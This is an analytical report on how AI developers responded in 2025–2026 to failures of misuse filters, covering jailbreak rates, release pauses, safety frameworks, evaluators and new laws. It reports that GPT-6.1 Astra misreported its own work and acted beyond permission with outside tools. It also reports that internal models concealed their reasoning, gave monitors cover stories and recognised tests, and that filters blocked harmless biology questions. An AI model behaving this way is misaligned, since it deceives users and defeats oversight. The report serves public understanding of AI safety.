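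Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, runs the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures the chance that a single attempt gets a model to comply with a harmful request. In November 2026, the chance for requests for help with chemical weapons was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 50% chance of succeeding within about 50 attempts on the first model and 12 on the second. Limiting attempts would help, as it would have at HSBC, and developers can ban accounts that keep trying. But a banned user can open another account more easily than a thief can find another victim with the same voice.

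A company can improve its result on such tests by making its model refuse more. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index on 1 December designed to prevent this. The index rewards models for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones, and tests whether they still refuse under common attacks.

The government institute may have less to report in future. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites reports that the institute would not get to test new models from either company, the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined. Anthropic has given private evaluators, including the nonprofit METR, access similar to that of its own employees. These evaluators may well see more than the institute did, but they have that access at the company's invitation.

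### Claude Fable 5, from launch to September

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with filters for cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic said in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that it had tuned the filters conservatively to release the model "both safely and quickly". When a filter triggered, an older and weaker model answered instead. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

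That is a lot more than 0.05% of queries, even allowing for the different units. If a session contains 20 queries, a filter that stops 0.05% of them affects about 1% of sessions. Fable's filters covered a much wider range of subjects, and a company in a hurry can compensate for an imprecise filter by making it block more, including users' harmless requests.

Even so, the filter failed almost immediately. Researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to identify flaws in software and, in one case, to write code that exploited a flaw. The US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, worldwide. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the government lifted the controls after 19 days and that the models returned on 1 July.

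Anthropic had patched the filter with a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. It also opened a programme for outside researchers to report further jailbreaks. The 99% figure applies to one known technique. Detectors of cloned speech had also done well on familiar fakes before missing many unfamiliar ones. Anthropic admitted that the new classifier would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

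In August Anthropic loosened the other filter, which had blocked almost every biology question at launch and become a running joke among users. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the company rewrote the classifier's rules over several weeks and cut biology questions passed to the weaker model by about 85%. Questions about symptoms and lab results now mostly got through, but virology and toxicology stayed restricted because Anthropic's tests had found that the model could significantly help someone trying to make a bioweapon.

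Rewriting the rules can reduce both kinds of error, which moving a threshold cannot do. The 85% shows only that the filter triggered less often. Judging whether safety suffered would also require the share of dangerous questions the filter caught before and after the change.

Anthropic again changed what its model may do with the September release of Fable 5.1. *System Card* (2026), the model's safety document, states that Fable 5.1 would help any user look for vulnerabilities in source code, which was part of what Amazon's researchers had needed a jailbreak to obtain in June. There are good reasons to allow this, since programmers must find flaws before they can fix them, and Anthropic's Opus 5 already did so. But a developer can make a filter look more reliable by allowing what it failed to stop, so a falling number of jailbreaks is little evidence that the filter has improved unless the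 rules stay the same.

For other cyber requests, Anthropic left a wider safety margin because the model had become more capable, and accepted that the filter would keep blocking some harmless uses. The filter gave false alarms less often than Fable 5's had at launch, but it still triggered more readily than Opus 5's. The company had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak.

### Why developers mostly patch

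The table sorts the documented responses to failure, including some for tools other than weapons filters.

| Tool and date | Failure | Response |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's detector of AI-written text, 2023 | Missed most AI text and accused human writers | Withdrawn |
| Grok's image tool, January 2026 | Made sexualised images of real people | Patched |
| Anthropic's first weapons filter, by January 2026 | Testers found 13 serious flaws | Patched with a new design |
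| Fable 5's cyber filter, June 2026 | Amazon's jailbreak | Patched while the model was offline |
| Fable 5's biology filter, August 2026 | Blocked harmless questions | Patched by narrowing the rules |
| Filters for Anthropic's next models, November 2026 | Below the company's own standard | Release paused until they improve |

OpenAI's text detector is the one clear case of a developer withdrawing its tool. OpenAI released it in January 2023 to help teachers and others tell whether a person or an AI had written a text. In the company's own test, it correctly flagged 26% of AI-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human-written ones. If 100 of 1,000 student essays were AI-written, it would flag 26 of those and 81 of the others, so about a quarter of the flagged essays would be AI-written. OpenAI published the test figures at launch and warned users not to rely on the tool alone. It withdrew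 the detector in July 2023 because of its low accuracy.

Withdrawing the detector was an easy decision for OpenAI because it was free, the company's other products did not depend on it, and its false accusations were embarrassing. Schools lost a tool for catching cheats, but it had not worked well.

A developer whose misuse filter is broken has no obvious substitute for it, whereas a bank can replace a voice check with a security question. Switching the filter off leaves the model unprotected. The developer can repair the filter, take the model out of service or keep the model running with the broken filter.

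Developers can respond to misuse by restricting access before they improve the filter. In January 2026, people used Grok, xAI's chatbot, on the social network X to make sexualised images of real women and children. X first limited image generation there to paying subscribers. Payment details make abusers easier to trace, but anyone who paid could still use the harmful function. Days later, after regulators and governments protested, X said it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothes.

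Cases in which a developer kept a broken filter are harder to document because the developer has no change to announce. The best evidence is the AI Security Institute's finding that widely known jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems. The institute did not name the systems, just as Ofcom did not name the services with weak age checks, so customers cannot tell which companies to press for a fix.

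### Anthropic holds back new models

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models (its most advanced) until it could improve its misuse filters. The filters were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require", according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026) describes a separate delay of at least six weeks to the training of the company's next model.

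None of the banks in the voice cases took the comparable step of keeping a new telephone service closed until its voice check could resist a good clone. Anthropic also acted without waiting for someone to publicly defeat the filters on the new models, whereas in June it had taken Fable 5 offline because of a government order.

The pause conflicts less with Anthropic's interests than it may seem to. A more capable model makes each missed attack more dangerous, and the June episode had shown that one jailbreak could leave a model with no customers for almost three weeks. Anthropic could also keep selling Fable 5.2, released on 9 November. Still, Amodei called the delays costly. He argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that such choices encourage other companies to follow, because job candidates and customers notice them.

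The arrangement's weakness is that Anthropic both sets the standard and decides when a filter meets it. The company can end the pause by improving the filter or by deciding that the current one is good enough. A published target, such as a maximum number of serious flaws per million attempts at a stated refusal rate, would let outsiders tell which it had done.

### Identity checks that unlock a less filtered model

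Anthropic sells the same model in two forms. Fable has strong filters and is open to everyone, while Mythos has weaker filters in cybersecurity and biology and is available only to vetted customers. At first, Mythos 5 went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. By November, Anthropic was inviting organisations in security and biomedical research to apply through two recently expanded verification programmes (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

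Vetting deals with the virologist's problem better than any change to the filter's threshold. It exempts the people the filter would wrongly block most often, who are also unlikely to be criminals. Anthropic can then keep a strict filter for everyone else and lose less business.

Offering Mythos to approved customers also gives attackers a second way in. If a jailbreak of Fable works once in 1,000 attempts and a false application for Mythos works once in 20, a well-organised group will apply, or steal an approved user's password. The fallback from voice checks to security questions created the same problem. Confirming an applicant's identity is also not enough, since a real employee of a real laboratory can misuse the model. Anthropic cannot easily measure how often its vetting fails, because an approved customer with bad intentions looks like any other until something goes wrong.

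OpenAI uses identity checks for similar purposes. Since 2025 it has asked organisations for a representative's government-issued ID before they can use some of its most advanced models in their own software. Like the check a bank runs when someone opens an account from home, this confirms that the person matches the document but doesn't show what they will do next.

### OpenAI's age prediction

In January 2026 OpenAI began estimating the age of ChatGPT users from their behaviour and account details, such as the times of day they were active. Accounts that seemed to belong to someone under 18 received stricter limits on sexual, violent and other sensitive content. Adults the software mistook for teenagers could prove their age with a selfie or an identity document through Persona. Persona was one of the suppliers named when a video game character passed Britain's age checks.

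The system had a commercial purpose as well as a protective one. In October 2025, Sam Altman had announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults once age checks were in place. A teenager wrongly classified as an adult would therefore get access to a product designed for adults, not just the ordinary chatbot.

The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that the software had at one point classed about 12% of minors as adults, which would have given them access to the erotic feature. A stricter threshold would have misclassified fewer minors but sent more adults to Persona, and many people are reluctant to hand over a face scan or a passport to use a chatbot.

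OpenAI postponed the feature, and later that month the Financial Times reported that the company had shelved it indefinitely. The error rate was one reason, but advisers and staff had also objected to the product itself. OpenAI kept using the age check for the stricter teenage settings, where a 12% error rate does less harm because a teenager it misses gets the same chatbot as before.

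## 2025 and 2026: AI release decisions under commercial pressure

OpenAI could shelve an erotic chat feature and keep selling ChatGPT. An AI developer loses much more by holding back a whole model, because its closest rivals may be only a few months behind. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a safety framework, a set of rules for which safeguards a model needs before the company trains it further or releases it. The companies write these rules themselves, and all three revised them in 2025 and 2026.

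### Anthropic gives up a promise to stop

In September 2023 Anthropic promised not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptably low. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) repeated the promise in May 2025. In February 2026 the company announced a rewritten policy that dropped the promise (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic now lists the safeguards it plans to adopt whatever its competitors do. It also recommends a more ambitious set for the whole industry, but will not commit to following those recommendations on its own.

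The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July gives a collective action problem as the reason against a developer pausing alone. It argues that if one careful developer paused while the others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen".

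The strength of this argument depends on small differences in risk. Suppose four careless developers each have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe and a careful fifth has a 0.5% chance. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 8.2% (1 − 0.98⁴ × 0.995). It falls to 7.8% if the careful company stops. But if its absence raises each rival's risk from 2% to more than about 2.12%, stopping increases the overall risk. Nobody could measure so small a change, so any company that thinks itself more careful than its rivals can use the argument to justify continuing.

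In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Mowshowitz says Anthropic abandoned several commitments, including one not to move ahead when doing so would be dangerous. The research group GovAI is less critical in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It thinks honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't follow, but worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. GovAI is right that a promise protects nobody if the company would break it under pressure. Still, a public promise is embarrassing to break, and Anthropic removed that deterrent before any rival had forced it to choose whether to keep its promise.

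Anthropic tightened its procedures at the same time. It must now publish a risk report every three to six months. If it justifies going ahead largely on the grounds that rivals' models create much of the danger anyway, the report now also needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects most of the directors, as well as from the chief executive and safety officer. Anthropic also plans to keep its misuse filters at least as robust as its first ones, whatever its competitors do. This is a low minimum, because its newer filters did better in tests and cost far less to run.

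### When Anthropic would wait for others

Anthropic kept two commitments to delay, and both depend on its competitors. Both apply to "highly capable" models, which cross the company's threshold for automating AI research. If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic must delay until its own safeguards are as good as theirs.

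Most likely, rivals will be close behind and at least one will have poor safeguards, in which case neither commitment applies. Dario Amodei wrote in November 2026 that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic will seldom have clear evidence of a lead. The company says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but that leaves the decision to its own judgement.

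Anthropic has also revised its threshold for automating AI research. One way to cross it is for AI progress to double in speed, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research. If computing power and algorithms each contribute a threefold improvement in a year, together they produce a ninefold improvement, and doubling the speed would make it 81-fold (9²). In July Anthropic specified that steady or slowing progress would not count, even if it would be far slower without AI tools.

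Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic declared the revised threshold met on 10 November, in a filing for its sale of shares, based on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had said that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, did not cross the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. Zinner notes that both statements can be true. One of the policy's stricter duties, an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report, may therefore not apply yet, because it begins only when a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold.

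### OpenAI and Google DeepMind revise their rules

In April 2025, ten months before Anthropic's rewrite, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework. One clause lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. Public acknowledgement is the most useful of these conditions because outsiders can check whether OpenAI has met it, while OpenAI alone judges whether it has met the others.

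Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reports that, in the same revision, OpenAI added categories for models that could copy themselves or conceal their abilities. The company also stopped specifically testing how persuasive its models were, although recent ones had already reached its "medium" risk level. OpenAI said it would address persuasion through its terms of use and by monitoring how people used the models.

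In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a second document to show how its practices fit new legal requirements in California and the European Union. It covers released models and, in some cases, models that only OpenAI's staff use, where the danger is that a model gets around human oversight. OpenAI kept its Preparedness Framework as the foundation, so the legal requirements added to its rules without replacing them.

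Google DeepMind mostly tightened its framework. It has published four versions since May 2024. In September 2025, it said it wanted to address risks in proportion to their severity (Google DeepMind, 2025). The latest version, *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026), appeared in April, seven weeks after Anthropic's rewrite. An independent analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, says that this version raised the security standard for models open to misuse, adding protection against insiders and well-resourced criminal or other non-state groups. The analysis finds the new section on governance thin, with limited accountability to anyone outside the company. The higher security standard is some evidence against GovAI's fear that others would follow Anthropic in loosening their rules, though Google had probably begun the revision before Anthropic's rewrite.

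In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google wrote that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Banks had also copied one another's voice checks, but none published a rule allowing it to weaken its security if a competitor did.

### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI was releasing models quickly in September 2026. It launched GPT-6 Astra early in the month and two more models a couple of weeks later (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). It planned to add GPT-6.1 Astra to ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not release the model, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

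GPT-6.1 Astra was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that it was less honest with users about what it had and had not done, and more likely to continue tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when this might be unsafe. OpenAI scrapped the release, which Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, calls a rare case of a major developer doing so for safety reasons.

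The decision shows that a company's own tests can lead it to stop a release, even under competitive pressure. Nobody outside OpenAI had shown that the model was unsafe, whereas British banks kept using voice checks that journalists had publicly fooled.

It was also a fairly easy case. OpenAI was already selling a substitute, GPT-6 Astra, that was only weeks old, and it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, only a month or so later than planned. The faults would have annoyed paying customers, who want a true account of what an AI agent has done with their files, so the safer choice was also better for sales. A harder test would be a model that its users like but that helps a few of them harm strangers.

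### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model from November to January, although it had no bad test result to explain. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei's main reasons, which were to improve the model's alignment (how well it does what people want) and the security of its weights, the files a thief would need to run it. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. Lotz notes that the announcement came less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut, when a company has strong reason to reassure new shareholders about growth.

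Anthropic also began an experiment with waiting periods. After training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research to make later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated what these measures would achieve. The table gives the median results from Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*.

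| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay to the milestone |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | about 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | about 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | about 2 months |
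| 60–90-day wait for every new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |

On this estimate, the 42-day pretraining delay postpones the danger by about 2.5 days, or 6% of the delay. This is probably because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime, so the company can make up most of the lost time. A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies again with each new model and slows the research itself.

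The forecasters think their figure for the pretraining delay is slightly too low, and they call the figures for the longer wait highly uncertain. They would also prefer to pause AI research as soon as possible, so they are not neutral judges of a six-week delay. More importantly, two or three days is a poor measure of whether the delay achieved its purpose. If six weeks of work make the weights much harder to steal, the delay reduces the risk even if the timetable hardly moves. An outsider would need security tests from before and after the delay to judge this.

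A commenter on StanislavKrym's post pointed out that Anthropic was also moving many researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. This may well hurt the company more than the delay, since it lasts longer and rivals don't have to do the same.

### What employees fear

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published a week before Amodei's essay, drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the strongest unreleased models could be released safely, and that these models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models. Employees also feared that executives would put profits before safety.

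OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us" and mentioned the pretraining delay. Neither reply refutes the employees, who fear what executives will do when holding back would hurt the company more. But anonymous sources who talk to a reporter are probably more worried than their average colleague, and the article describes no case of executives overruling a failed safety test.

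Anthropic also told Mills that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. A bank can end the danger from a voice check by switching it off, but a developer that withholds a model can still use it for its own research. According to Mills, unreleased models caused some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. A company could therefore look cautious by postponing a release while its staff use the model to build the next one. The 14-day wait briefly limits this internal use, but a pause on general releases does not.

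### Outside assessors

A journalist could test Lloyds' voice check by telephone without the bank's permission, but outsiders need an AI company's permission to test an unreleased model. Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to give it. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that six METR employees would receive access much like its own staff's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). The four organizations publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

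Anthropic's framework has separate rules for people who review its risk reports. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in the company, and they can publish anything that is not confidential, including criticism of its conduct. Confidential information includes a model's design, size and cost, so a reviewer who thinks a model's design makes it dangerous could state the disagreement but not fully explain it. Reviewers are also asked whether any redaction is material to their disagreements with the company, which partly compensates for this restriction.

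In July Anthropic also narrowed the group of employees who must receive the completely unredacted report, from everyone with regular clearance to at least 200 people. It cited the sensitivity of some information and the company's growth. The change makes leaks less likely, but fewer people can notice if the public version omits something important.

The main weakness of these arrangements is that they are voluntary for the developer. Amodei proposes that the law require every frontier company to admit such evaluators, and Lifland's group supports this proposal. A legal duty would help most at companies that have not invited any evaluators.

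### Laws on incidents, audits and liability

Some US states now require AI developers to disclose the kind of record that banks never published about their voice checks. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026) from the payments news site The Paypers. The law firm Morrison Foerster reports in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028.

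New York's act applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and its maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million. That is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company it covers, so a company under pressure to release a model could easily afford the fine. The reports may matter more, since a regulator that receives them from every developer can see which safeguards keep failing. Ross Anderson thought that aviation had a shared record of this kind and that banking lacked one.

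Changing who pays would be a stronger incentive, as it was for British banks after October 2024. The draft SAFE AI Act in the US Congress would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

Amodei's position is narrower. In a passage quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he argues that developers should pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they obeyed AI regulations. British scam victims don't have to prove that their bank was careless, but under Amodei's rule the victim of a cyberattack might have to show which model the attacker used, that the model made a difference and that its developer was careless. Few victims could do this without the developer's records.

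Developers cannot simply agree to slow down together, because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. The Associated Press reported that in September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the experts who responded opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance. A law that sets the same waiting period for everyone would largely avoid the problem, because companies could comply without making an agreement with each other. It would also weaken the argument that a careful company cannot wait because its rivals won't, at least where those rivals are American.

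### Who pays, and who can see the failure

AI developers bear less of the loss from their failures than British banks do. A bank that lets a thief into an account usually refunds the customer. When a model helps someone make a weapon, the victims are strangers, and even strict liability could not make the developer pay in full for the worst cases. A company worth $1 trillion can cover at most 10% of the losses from a $10 trillion catastrophe. For such harms, a developer's incentives are closer to Meta's with scam ads than to a bank's with stolen deposits.

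A developer can lose a lot of business over a smaller failure, as Anthropic did when it had to suspend Fable 5 in June 2026. No British bank lost a comparable share of its business when a cloned voice passed its phone check.

Some failures are easier to detect than others. A jailbreak is as easy to demonstrate as a voice clone, and developers can search past conversations for misuse they missed at the time. A bank has less to search for, since a good clone looks like an ordinary login. A misaligned model, unlike a cloned voice, may hide the failure itself by recognizing that it is being tested and behaving better. Sources told Mills that the most advanced internal models had shown patterns of concealing their reasoning or giving a cover story to satisfy their monitors.

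### Substitutes, irreversible harm and attack rates

A developer with doubts about a new model can nearly always keep selling the old one, which made shelving GPT-6.1 Astra easier than leaving ID.me was for the US tax agency. But a customer such as a software company can also switch quickly to a rival's model, whereas few people would change banks over a voice check. How much business a developer loses by waiting therefore depends on how good its rivals' models are, which is why the safety frameworks refer to them.

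Banks and AI developers differ most clearly in whether they can reverse the harm. A bank can keep a weak check, watch its fraud losses and change its approach if they rise, because it can refund its customers. This made it defensible for British banks to keep voice checks, with some limits, in 2023 and 2024. An AI developer can't sensibly wait for comparable figures on biological attacks, and it can't recall stolen model weights. The absence of a disaster so far is also weaker evidence of safety for a developer, because the harms that matter most are rare and very large.

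Developers know more than banks did about some attack rates. Anthropic has published how many serious flaws paid testers found in its filters, whereas HSBC never published how often impostors passed Voice ID. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes an automated system for finding jailbreaks. The goal was for it to do at least as well as all the participants in the company's bounty programme combined. Anthropic compared the two on its biological weapons filters and declared the goal met in October 2026, almost three months early. The company can use such a system to attack a filter before release instead of waiting for someone else to do it.

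No similar rate exists for a model that sabotages its developer's work. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, instead makes a qualitative argument and concludes, for example, that severe and pervasive hidden misalignment is "very unlikely". It lists as limitations that models may recognise tests more often, and have stronger hidden abilities, than the company believes. Acknowledging this is more candid than HSBC's claim that nobody could copy a voice, but there is no count of past cases against which to check "very unlikely".

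### Why developers might do better than banks

Amodei bases his claim that rivals copy responsible choices partly on hiring. When recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz suspects that some candidates mention a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would give rivals a false impression of how much it matters to recruits. Even so, AI companies compete hard for a small number of researchers, many of whom care about safety, whereas banks never had to worry about losing their best engineers over voice checks.

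Developers can also repair a model for all its users at once, without re-enrolling millions of people. Because they publish their safety frameworks, an employee or journalist can compare a decision with the rule meant to govern it. Lloyds had no published rule for when it would stop trusting voices, so nobody could make that comparison. The comparison is less useful when a company replaces a firm commitment with a goal, as Anthropic did in February 2026. Anthropic says in its policy that it will try not to lower a goal merely because it has failed to reach it, and readers can check its public archive of old goals to see whether it does so.
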